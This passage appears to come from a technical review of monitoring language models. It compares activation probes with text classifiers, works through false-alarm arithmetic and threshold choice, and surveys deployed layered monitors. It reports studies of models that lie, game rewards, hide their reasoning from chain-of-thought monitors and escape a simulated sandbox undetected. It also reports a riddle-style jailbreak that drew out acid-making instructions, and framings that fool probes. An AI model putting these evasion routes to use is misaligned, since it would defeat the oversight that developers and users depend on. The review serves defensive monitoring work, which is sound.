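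The perfect scores may not carry over to ordinary lies. Because the prompt states the secret bit, the probe may only be detecting a copy of it. When models had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, probes fitted on both kinds of conversation still did well in the later layers, but those models lied less consistently. The remedy also requires labelled examples of deception, which an operator may not have for a model not yet caught lying.

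### What each class has to contain

A Gaussian monitor fitted only on conversations with allies would have the same problem. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is +1 or −1 depending on the secret bit, and the second is +3 or −3 depending on the expected answer. Each coordinate also has independent noise with variance 1. With allies, the class means are (1, 3) and (−1, −3), so the monitor's weights are proportional to (1, 3), and it separates the two classes almost perfectly.

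With a rival, a secret bit of one gives an average activation of (1, −3), for a score of 1 − 9 = −8. A secret bit of zero gives a score of +8. The monitor's AUROC on rivals is below 0.001.

If half the training conversations are with rivals, the class means become (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The expected answer no longer affects the score, and the AUROC is 0.92 with both audiences. If rival conversations make up 10% of each class, the AUROC on rivals is only about 0.20. The AUROC rises above 0.5 once rival conversations exceed one-sixth of the examples.

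Using the covariance helps considerably. When each class contains both audiences, the expected answer varies within the class, so the inverse covariance gives it less weight. A monitor that used only the difference in means would have an AUROC above 0.5 on rivals only if they made up more than four-ninths of the examples.

A builder should therefore list the things that might coincide with lying, such as the audience, the instructions, the topic and the wording of the reply, and make each equally common in both classes. FIBS does this for one word, the "Yes" or "No" answer.

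The closest published test of class statistics on lies, *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), uses differences between class means but no covariance. It studies models that deny knowing the answer to a dangerous question they can answer. Llama-3.3-70B told 139 lies, of which 125 were denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without reading any activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916.

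The researchers computed one of their directions by subtracting the mean activation when the model played honest characters from the mean when it played deceptive ones. Adding characters who falsely denied knowing something improved detection of such denials, but mainly because the direction then responded to the wording of a denial. The researchers checked this on replies that consisted only of "I do not know the answer." On Llama, the direction separated lies from honest denials no better than random directions might.

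To remove the effect of the answers' wording, Al Zami and colleagues wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, then followed every question with the same denials, which were lies only when the model could answer. The difference between the two class means separated the lies from the honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. The wording of the questions could still have contributed, since a text classifier could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time. They also compared six detectors, including trained probes, at thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. None caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

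## Comparison with classifiers that read the text

Activation monitors and text classifiers have performed about equally well in several tests. The Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator roughly matched the guard model WildGuard on harmful prompts, and the FIBS probes beat most text monitors at catching agents with a secret task. The two kinds of monitor differ more in the information available to them, who can run them and how much compute they need. Several large AI developers now combine the two.

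### What each kind of monitor can know

A text classifier can apply a written policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) generates training examples from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. When the policy changes, the developers edit the list and generate new examples. An activation monitor isn't built from such a list, so its developers have to relabel examples and refit it. This works only if the model's activations differ between content the new policy allows and content it forbids.

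Access to the model also matters. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* notes that a closed model's developers can read its activations but its customers cannot. A customer can replay the transcript through an open model and read that model's activations, as *AgentDecept* does. But those activations show how the open model represents the text, and may contain nothing about what the closed model left out.

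A text classifier's performance also depends on how much of the exchange it reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes an attack in which the user poses a riddle about making "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", and the model replies in the same terms with instructions for making hydrochloric acid. A classifier that reads only the reply gets text that resembles a fairy tale. An exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the reply together, can identify the substitutions. An activation monitor gets this context without extra work, because attention has already brought information from the prompt into the activations of the reply. This context is not always enough, as TrajGuard's trouble with ciphers showed.

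Activations can also reveal what the text omits. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes caught cases of reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) that chain-of-thought monitors had missed. The internal signal is a difference in means computed on simple synthetic code examples, so it is a class-conditional statistic. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result.

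An activation monitor inherits the monitored model's misunderstandings. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested their probe on about 100 difficult prompts. Humour sometimes lowered its score on dangerous requests, perhaps because the monitored model misread the intent. Ethical-sounding language, as in a request about "responsible money laundering", could also fool it. A separate text classifier makes mistakes too, but often on different prompts. But if the monitored model is much more capable than any classifier the operator can afford, its activations may reflect an understanding the classifier lacks.

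### Why reading activations costs so little

For each token, a linear probe on one layer takes about two operations per coordinate, while a separate language model takes about two per parameter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that probing every layer of Gemma 3 27B takes 377,000 operations per token, while a pass through the much smaller Gemma 3 4B takes 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many. The calculation uses 4,096 coordinates per layer instead of the model's actual 5,376, but correcting this hardly changes the comparison.

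McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes use a million times less computation than monitors that read the text, and simple arithmetic supports this. Their main probe reads one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, where an activation has 8,192 coordinates. For each token, it computes one weighted sum for how much attention to give the token and another for how high the stakes look, which takes about 33,000 operations. A text monitor with 12 billion parameters needs about 24 billion operations per token, or 730,000 times as many, and one with 70 billion parameters needs over four million times as many.

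The estimated saving in computation applies only if the monitored model is already running. Running Llama-3.3-70B just to obtain the activations would require computing the first 31 of its 80 layers. This would take about 54 billion operations per token, more than twice as many as the 12-billion-parameter text monitor uses.

### Accuracy in the high-stakes study

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as those about medical or investment decisions. Many of these conversations are harmless, so "high-stakes" does not mean "harmful". They trained the probes on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and tool use. They compared the probes with Llama and Gemma models used as text monitors, which were either prompted or fine-tuned on the same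 synthetic data.

The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. They beat the one-billion-parameter text monitors, both versions of Gemma 3 12B, and the instructed version of Llama-3.1-8B. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the instructed versions of Gemma 3 27B and Llama-3.3-70B tended to outperform the probes.

The probes compared less favourably at a strict threshold. At a 1% FPR, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best text monitor caught 55%. The instructed Llama-3.1-8B also caught more than the probes at this threshold, despite its lower AUROC. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the text monitors should act alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

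Labelled conversations from the intended application improved the probes considerably. As few as 32 helped, and with more the probes outperformed the instructed Llama-3.3-70B. The fine-tuned text monitors might have improved too, but the researchers did not give them these examples. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test conversations, so a trained monitor could score better by learning how GPT-4o labels high stakes, which the instructed monitors had no chance to do.

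Combining the two kinds of monitor saved money. The researchers sent the cases the probe was least certain about to a text monitor and averaged the two scores. With the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, sending 40% of cases gave the same AUROC as running the text monitor on all of them.

This routing rule may not suit real traffic. It treats a case as uncertain if its score is near the median, which makes sense for test sets that are half high-stakes. If only 1% of conversations were high-stakes, a good probe would rank nearly all of them in the top few per cent, so the middle 40% would contain almost none. An operator should usually send the highest-scoring cases instead.

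### A probe in front of a text classifier

Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* routes cases that way. It guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the exchange as the model writes, and if the score passes a lenient threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is

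0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

so the probe still affects the verdict after the classifier has read the exchange.

The researchers kept the probe's score because the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes. They tested earlier versions on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, almost matching the Haiku classifier. A weighted average of their scores let through substantially fewer attacks than either alone, and the improvement was larger than that from averaging two text classifiers. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

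Anthropic then compared four complete systems. Testers tried to find high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The compute column shows how much compute each system adds, relative to the amount the first system adds.

| System | Compute | Vulnerabilities found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
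| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute figures follow almost exactly from the design. In the third system, the small classifier reads all the traffic and accounts for 77% of the compute. Replacing it with a probe that uses almost no compute leaves 23% of 27.8, or 6.4. The probe also sends on only 5.5% of traffic, compared with about 10% for the small classifier, which lowers the total to 3.5. When a probe is placed in front of a text classifier, almost all the compute therefore goes to the traffic the probe passes on, so a million-fold saving on the probe reduces the whole system's compute only eightfold.

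The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the last three systems. At the third system's rate, the testers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities in the fourth, and they found one. Together, the three systems that read the whole exchange had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large in that direction about one time in twenty. The questions and the rewards for testers also changed during testing. These results are therefore moderate evidence that reading the prompt and reply together helps. The evidence that the probe makes the whole system more robust comes mainly from the earlier test on 7,000 exchanges.

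The probe did not reduce refusals, either. Anthropic compares the 0.05% rate with 0.38% for the original 2025 system, but both text-only exchange systems in the table had lower refusal rates. The rate includes justified refusals, so it is not a false-positive rate.

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes a similar system from Google DeepMind, which also starts with a probe and passes suspicious cases to a language model. The probe is used to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and it reads only the user's input, at a single middle layer. Existing jailbreaks succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method in the study.

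### OpenAI's layers and the random sample

Both of those systems look for misuse by users. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes layered monitoring of the company's own AI agents during internal use:

1. Activation probes check the model's internal activity at every token it generates.
2. A language model reviews what the probes flag.
3. An investigative agent looks into the cases that still seem suspicious.
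4. A further automated investigation follows, and people respond to what it finds.

Each layer uses more resources per case than the one before but handles fewer cases. The weakness of any such sequence is that incidents the first layer misses never reach the later ones. If the probes score an incident as normal, even an excellent reviewer cannot catch it, and the reviewer's statistics would not reveal the miss. OpenAI therefore also passes on a random sample of activity that the probes did not flag.

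The sample measures the probes' misses. Suppose agents take a million steps, the probes flag 10,000 of them and the reviewers confirm 80 as harmful. The reviewers also check a random 10,000 of the 990,000 unflagged steps and find one harmful step. That suggests about 99 harmful steps among all the unflagged ones, so the probes' true-positive rate would be

80 / (80 + 99) = 45%

However, one finding is very weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 3 to 550, which gives a true-positive rate between 13% and 97%. With a sample of 100,000 and ten findings, that range would narrow to between 31% and 63%. When harm is rare, a useful estimate requires a large sample or a long collection period.

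The estimate measures the probes against the reviewers' judgements, so it leaves out any harm that both miss. Planted incidents can help because the operator knows the correct label in advance. OpenAI also tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The builder can also use the sample as training data, since confirmed harm in it shows which cases the probes score too low, information that flagged cases cannot provide.

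### Why text is becoming weaker evidence

Developers have become more interested in internal signals partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

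*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, states that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous limit among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. A monitor that reads the chain of thought cannot read reasoning that a model does not write down. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do so in ordinary use.

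In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

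OpenAI researchers Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that larger, more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chain of thought. They found that models that predict text better can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over what it writes. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor.

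Reasoning that a model doesn't write down still has to pass through its activations, so a monitor that reads them could in principle detect it. A particular probe may still miss it, and AISI's sandbox monitor read no activations, so the test cannot show that a probe would have caught the escapes. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether any dangerous states are detectable only from a model's activations. Some of the best evidence that such states exist comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who studied matched denials that were worded much the same whether or not the model was lying.

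### Which combination suits which deployment

The best-supported choice for a company that runs its own model for millions of users is to run a probe on every exchange and a text classifier on those the probe flags. The company also needs to check a random sample of the rest to tell how much the probe misses.

A business that uses a closed model through an interface has to rely on text. It should give the classifier the whole exchange, along with the agent's actions and reasoning if the provider makes them available. An operator who runs an open model for a few hundred users could put a text classifier on everything, because the bill would be so small that even a million-fold reduction would save little money. An activation monitor would then be worth adding mainly because it makes different mistakes from the text classifier, and the operator should measure how many extra cases it catches.

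When an agent can move money or change access rights, the operator should run both monitors on every such action and let either one stop it, because a single missed action can do enough damage to justify the extra monitoring. If the monitors ran in sequence, the text monitor would see only what the probe had flagged, and harm that is obvious from the text could get through if the probe missed it.

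Published accounts of deployed systems describe trained probes, not necessarily Gaussian class models. A shared-covariance Gaussian monitor is also a linear probe and could do the same job, but nobody has shown that it would work as well. Anthropic's probe performs well partly because of a training method that class statistics don't use. Its training labels apply to whole exchanges, although most of a harmful reply may be harmless. The training therefore weights each token by the exponential of its current score, so a token that scores +5 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −1. Weighting tokens this way reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, as did smoothing scores over neighbouring tokens, and combining the two worked best.

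Computing the harmful mean from every token of the same replies would pull it toward the harmless mean. If 20 tokens in a 500-token reply are harmful and the rest resemble ordinary text, the computed mean is only 4% of the way from the harmless mean to the true harmful one. The direction between the two means might stay the same, but harmless tokens would make up 96% of the harmful class and largely determine its spread. Anyone using a Gaussian monitor as the first stage should label the specific harmful passages, or fit the class statistics only to the tokens that an earlier probe scores highest.

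## False alarms and what they cost

When harmful exchanges are rare, even a monitor with a low false-positive rate raises far more false alarms than true ones. Each false alarm takes up a reviewer's time or denies an answer to somebody who did nothing wrong. The operator therefore has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each harmful exchange caught, which depends on what happens after an alarm.

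### Ten million exchanges a day

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% catches 90 of the harmful exchanges. It also flags about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is correct. With a stricter threshold, the TPR might fall to 50% and the FPR to 0.01%. The monitor would then raise 50 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

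The share of alarms that are correct is the monitor's precision. If π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, known as the base rate, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

For half the alarms to be correct at a TPR of 90%, the FPR would have to be about one in 111,000. Axelsson made the same argument about software that detects computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), concluding that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a system's performance.

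Evaluations of AI monitors often assume much higher base rates. *StepShield* (2026) tests monitors on AI agent runs, 8.1% of which are rogue. A language-model judge with a TPR of 95.4% and an FPR of 5.6% has a precision of 60% on this test. If one run in 100,000 were rogue, the same judge would raise about 5,900 false alarms for each true alarm. A second monitor in the test catches 86% of rogue runs but also flags 78% of the others, so its precision is 8.9%, barely above the 8.1% expected from flagging runs at random.

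*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models predict unethical actions before they happen, sets a minimum standard for a useful monitor, which must miss at most 25% of cases and have a precision of at least 70% at a base rate of 8%. None of the models tested met both conditions. A monitor that misses 25% of cases would need an FPR of about 2.8% or less to reach that precision. At a base rate of one in 100,000, it would need an FPR of about one in 311,000 or less.

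### Adding a reviewer

A reviewer can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the reviewer checks every alarm from the more lenient monitor and keeps 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones:

| System | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient monitor | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Strict monitor | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| Lenient monitor, then reviewer | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |

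The two-stage system raises as many false alarms as the strict monitor but catches 31 more harmful exchanges. At one minute per alarm, human review would take about 1,670 hours a day, or 208 eight-hour shifts, so a language model would have to do it. People could then check the remaining 1,081 alarms in a little over two shifts.

The calculation multiplies the monitor's rates by the reviewer's, giving a TPR of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and an FPR of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%. This is valid only if the reviewer's errors are independent of the monitor's, both among harmful exchanges and among harmless ones. In practice, both may well flag the same harmless question about poisons. If the reviewer kept 10% of the monitor's false alarms instead of 1%, 10,000 would remain.

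The second stage in *Constitutional Classifiers++* similarly lets through more than 99% of what the probe sends it. The evidence that the two stages make different mistakes comes from attempted attacks, so it doesn't show that their errors are independent on harmless exchanges.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

If p is the probability that an exchange is harmful, staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. The operator should raise an alarm when the first is larger, which means when

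p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the theory behind such decisions. The same rule in terms of the log-likelihood ratio is

log-likelihood ratio > ln(C_false / C_miss) + ln((1 − π) / π)

The last term is 11.5 when one exchange in 100,000 is harmful. When harm is this rare, flagging an exchange therefore requires strong evidence, unless a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

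Both costs depend on what the alarm triggers. Suppose a harmful reply does $10,000 of damage. Blocking it prevents all the damage, but blocking a harmless reply costs $5 in lost goodwill. Holding the reply for human review costs 50 cents and prevents 90% of the damage. Keeping a log costs a tenth of a cent and is worth $500 if the exchange was harmful, because investigators can trace the user and improve the monitor. With these invented figures, the thresholds are:

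| Action | Cost if harmless | Gain if harmful | Act if probability of harm exceeds | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | $5 | $10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 3.9 |
| Human review | $0.50 | $9,000 | 1 in 18,000 | 1.7 |
| Log | $0.001 | $500 | 1 in 500,000 | −1.6 |

The average exchange has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, so the operator should log everything except exchanges that look clearly safe.

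The table compares each action with doing nothing. If review is available, blocking is worth its extra cost over review only when the probability of harm exceeds about 1 in 220, so an operator with good reviewers should block much less often than one without. If a wrongful refusal cost $100 instead of $5, perhaps because it interrupted a day's work, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 11.

A detector can be good enough for human review but not for automatic action. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a detector for AI agents that wrongly report success. When it flags 10% of runs, it catches 72% of the false reports, while the best language-model judge catches 13%. Half of its flags are false alarms, so the paper recommends using it to choose what a person should check, not to trigger action automatically.

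The rule also needs accurate probabilities, which few monitors provide. A builder can instead choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates on labelled examples, with weights based on how bad each error is and on the base rate. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) did something similar for Google DeepMind's cyberattack probes, minimising a weighted average of error rates with a weight of 5 for missed attacks and 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 100,000 were an attack, these weights would make one miss count as much as 10,000 false alarms.

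They had first tried a weight of 1 for misses, but found that the probes then missed too many attacks. These are the test results for their selected type of probe:

| Test prompts | Miss weight 1 | Miss weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |

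The higher weight halved the misses on short attacks but more than tripled the false alarms. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of only 2, because they considered occasional errors there acceptable. The data they used to choose thresholds contained no such questions, so this weight affected the reported test score but not the threshold.

### Why AUROC misleads here

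At 10 million exchanges a day, an FPR of 1% means 100,000 false alarms, so many operators can only use a monitor at FPRs below 1%. AUROC covers FPRs from 0 to 100%, so this range contributes at most 0.01 to it. A monitor that caught nothing at FPRs below 1% and everything above would have an AUROC of 0.99 but be useless to these operators. *Cost Curves* (2006) quotes a more general objection, that averaging over all possible costs is worthless if the known costs already determine which of two classifiers is better.

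In *AgentDecept*, published in October 2026, the probe for false reports and a combined detector that also covers concealment and evasive wording both have a high AUROC but weak detection at strict thresholds. Each run's score is the highest score of any token the agent wrote.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 2% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
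| Any deception | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 2% tripled the share of false reports caught, to 56.8%. With only 37 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 73%.

These FPRs are per harmless turn, and the agents averaged 16 turns per run. If false alarms were spread randomly across turns, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of harmless runs. The AUROC of 0.979 implies that at most 2.6% were flagged, or 7 of the 295. At the 1% threshold, 30 of the 37 false reports scored too low to raise an alarm, so any harmless run that was flagged scored higher than all 30. If 15% of harmless runs had been flagged, the AUROC could not have exceeded 0.88. Therefore, either the false alarms were concentrated in a few runs, or the turns used to set the threshold were harder than those in the test.

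Llorente-Saguer's study of 12 small models, from April 2026, compares three ways of fitting a harm detector to the same examples. These are the averages across models:

| Method | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Direction optimised for ranking | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference in means | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Angle from a fitted direction | 0.962 | 60.7% |

The first two methods differ by 0.7 percentage points in AUROC and 9.1 points in TPR, 13 times as much. A ratio of this size is normal for good detectors. If the scores of both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, AUROCs of 0.975 and 0.982 would correspond to TPRs of 67% and 74%. AUROC has little room to rise near its maximum, so small differences there can correspond to large differences in TPR.

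The same applies to choices about how to read the activations. On four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer compared plain prompts with prompts in each model's expected chat format, reading activations at the last token in both cases. The chat format raised the average AUROC from 0.972 to 0.993 and the TPR at 1% FPR from 69% to 91%. At that FPR, the detector missed more than three times as many harmful prompts in the plain format as in the chat format.

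In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) found a similar pattern on nine larger models. Their multi-layer probe beat the best single-layer probe by 0.014 in AUROC, but by 7.9 percentage points in true-positive rate at a 3% false-positive rate. They attribute the small difference in AUROC to the many prompts whose wording makes the answer obvious. Builders should compare monitors at the false-positive rate the operator can tolerate.

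### Harmless requests on dangerous subjects

A monitor that rarely flags ordinary prompts may still often flag harmless prompts about dangerous subjects. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, July 2026) tested this with pairs of requests on the same topic and in a similar form. In each pair, one request asks for something harmful and the other for legitimate work such as analysis or moderation.

Schwarz fitted a difference in means for each of five models, using 100 harmful requests and 100 everyday instructions. The threshold was the score that 95% of a further 100 harmful requests exceeded. With direction and threshold fixed, Schwarz then tested the monitors on 70 matched pairs and on XSTest, a collection of 250 safe requests that sound dangerous:

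| Model | Harmful requests blocked (of 70) | Matched harmless requests blocked (of 70) | XSTest requests blocked (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 69 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 69 | 69 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66 | 57 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70 | 68 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 | 48 | 0 |

The monitors blocked 94% to 100% of the harmful requests and 69% to 99% of the matched harmless ones. Their AUROCs were at least 0.996 on the broader test but fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the matched pairs.

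False alarms probably occur because topic can stand in for harm in the training examples. Harmful requests in standard collections involve topics like weapons and malware, while everyday instructions involve topics like recipes and essays, so a monitor can separate them by topic without detecting what the user wants done. Suppose a dangerous topic adds 5 to the score and a harmful aim adds 1. Everyday requests then score 0 and harmful ones 6, so a threshold of 4 separates them perfectly. But a legitimate request on a dangerous topic scores 5, so the monitor blocks it.

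Two results support this explanation. In 83% to 93% of pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner, so the monitors responded to the request's aim, but too weakly for one threshold to work across subjects. Schwarz also trained two text classifiers that measured only how often words or strings of letters occurred. Their AUROCs were 0.976 and 0.987 on the broader test, almost as high as those of the activation monitors, but only 0.535 and 0.567 on the matched pairs. A classifier can therefore score well on the broader test by recognising little more than vocabulary.

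The threshold was lenient because Schwarz set it from harmful requests alone, without limiting false alarms. Choosing new thresholds using some of the matched pairs helped, but the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate on the remaining pairs was still 23% to 33%. Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers, trained on the same broad examples, blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

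Monitors that used a covariance did much better. Schwarz fitted two kinds to about 3,000 requests from 43 harmful and harmless categories, and set their thresholds on separate requests from the same collection. They caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. They also had more varied examples and read the activations differently, so the covariance may not explain the improvement. Their false-alarm rate on the pairs was still at least 60 times the rate on the threshold-setting requests, where they had blocked one harmless request in 479.

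The activations contained the information needed to tell the requests in each pair apart, since classifiers trained on some matched pairs had AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on others. A builder should therefore include legitimate requests on every dangerous subject the monitor covers. Schwarz's results may not hold exactly for real traffic, because language models wrote the requests and one person checked the labels. A second language model agreed that 93% of the pairs shared a topic but only 72% shared a form, so part of the difference in scores may come from phrasing.

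### Who pays for false alarms

An average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose one exchange in a thousand comes from a chemist or security researcher, and a monitor wrongly refuses 30% of those and 0.02% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.05%, but these specialists receive 60% of the wrongful refusals. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts. Using text instead of activations did not remove the disparity. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, flagged 14% of the security questions and 0.3% of the coding prompts.

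A monitor that sees only the conversation cannot avoid some of these errors, because the same answer can be harmful or harmless depending on who asked for it and why (Wybitul, 2025). For example, a vaccine researcher might ask which features of a virus human antibodies recognise, but so might someone trying to evade immunity. Wybitul proposes detecting the topic and then checking whether the user has the required verification. This would suit the monitors that Schwarz tested, which are much better at recognising a dangerous subject than at judging the request. However, legitimate users without credentials, such as students or independent researchers, would still be refused.

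Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to make classifiers and refusal training robust without making a model worse at harmless requests. The harm from a refusal depends on what else the user can do. A person who wants a summary of a crime novel can rephrase the request, while a security team responding to an attack may lose time it cannot recover.

Acting only after repeated alarms from one account would spare many users the effects of false alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses rules of this general kind, which wait before responding to a signal. If a user sends ten harmless requests a day and each has an independent 1% chance of an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 9.6%, and the chance of three or more is about 0.01%. The independence assumption fails for a toxicologist, whose requests resemble one another and may all raise alarms. Waiting also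 lets the first harmful replies through, so it is better suited to deciding whether to suspend an account than whether to block a single reply that could do great damage.

False alarms take up human reviewers' time and attention. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) warns that a high false-alarm rate can overwhelm human oversight, and UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection* lecture says that people may disable or ignore a system that raises frequent false alarms. In the two-stage example, a person would see about 12 false alarms for every true one. Without the language-model reviewer, they would see more than 1,100, and someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99.9% of the time. An operator can check whether reviewers are dismissing alarms too readily by occasionally adding known harmful cases to the queue and measuring how many they catch.

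Human review also reduces users' privacy, because a false alarm can lead a stranger to read a harmless conversation. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI shows people only agent sessions that appear problematic, which the company argues limits broader human review. The number of harmless sessions people read then depends mainly on the monitor's false-positive rate.

### How many harmless examples a low rate requires

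Gao's minimum of 299 harmless cases for a 1% limit follows a general rule. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n independent harmless examples, the operator can be 95% confident only that the false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. Verifying a rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless examples with no false alarms, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. Verifying a rate of one in 111,000, at which half the alarms would be correct, takes about 333,000.

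These are minimum sizes, and a good monitor can easily fail such a test. If its actual false-alarm rate is 0.005%, half the 0.01% target, it will raise 1.5 false alarms on average in 30,000 examples, and the chance of it raising none is only 22%. With 200,000 examples, it could raise up to 12 false alarms and still meet the target with 95% confidence. It would pass this larger test about 79% of the time.

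Research datasets are much smaller. Llorente-Saguer's test has 750 harmless prompts, so the threshold for a 1% FPR depends on the seven or eight that score highest, and its true FPR could be from about 0.5% to 2%. Three of Schwarz's monitors blocked none of the 250 XSTest requests, but the 95% confidence interval for their FPR still extends to 1.5%, which would mean 150,000 false alarms a day on the example service.

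A large service can estimate its overall FPR without labelling any exchanges. If only one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, almost every alarm is false, so the share of traffic that raises an alarm nearly equals the FPR. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, an FPR of 0.01% produces about 1,000 false alarms daily, enough to measure the rate to within about 6%. Anthropic collected this kind of data on real traffic throughout December 2025 by recording what its system would have refused, without refusing anything.

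The FPR is hard to measure for people who work on sensitive subjects. Their requests are a tiny share of traffic, and an alarm on one of them is more likely to be correct, so somebody has to read and label each case. To verify that the FPR for toxicology questions is no higher than 1%, the operator needs at least 299 harmless ones with no false alarms, and as many again for every other subject. Schwarz's main test has only seven harmless requests in each category. That was enough to reveal rates near 100%, but even zero false alarms in seven requests would have been consistent with an FPR of 35%.

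## Changed inputs, updated models and deliberate evasion

A monitor's measured error rates apply only while the requests and the model resemble those the operator tested. The stored means and covariance describe past activations, so they go out of date when users ask for different things or the developer updates the model. Someone trying to evade the monitor will also look for inputs unlike those it was fitted on.

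### What a shift does to the scores

Suppose a monitor reads a single coordinate. Safe activations have a mean of 0, harmful ones have a mean of 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives an FPR of 1%. The table shows what happens if the activations change and the monitor doesn't:

| Change | AUROC | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 1.0% | 95% |
| Both classes move up by 1 | 0.998 | 9.2% | 99.6% |
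| Both classes move down by 1 | 0.998 | 0.04% | 75% |
| Safe standard deviation grows to 1.5 | 0.987 | 6.0% | 95% |
| Harmful mean falls to 1 | 0.760 | 1.0% | 9.2% |

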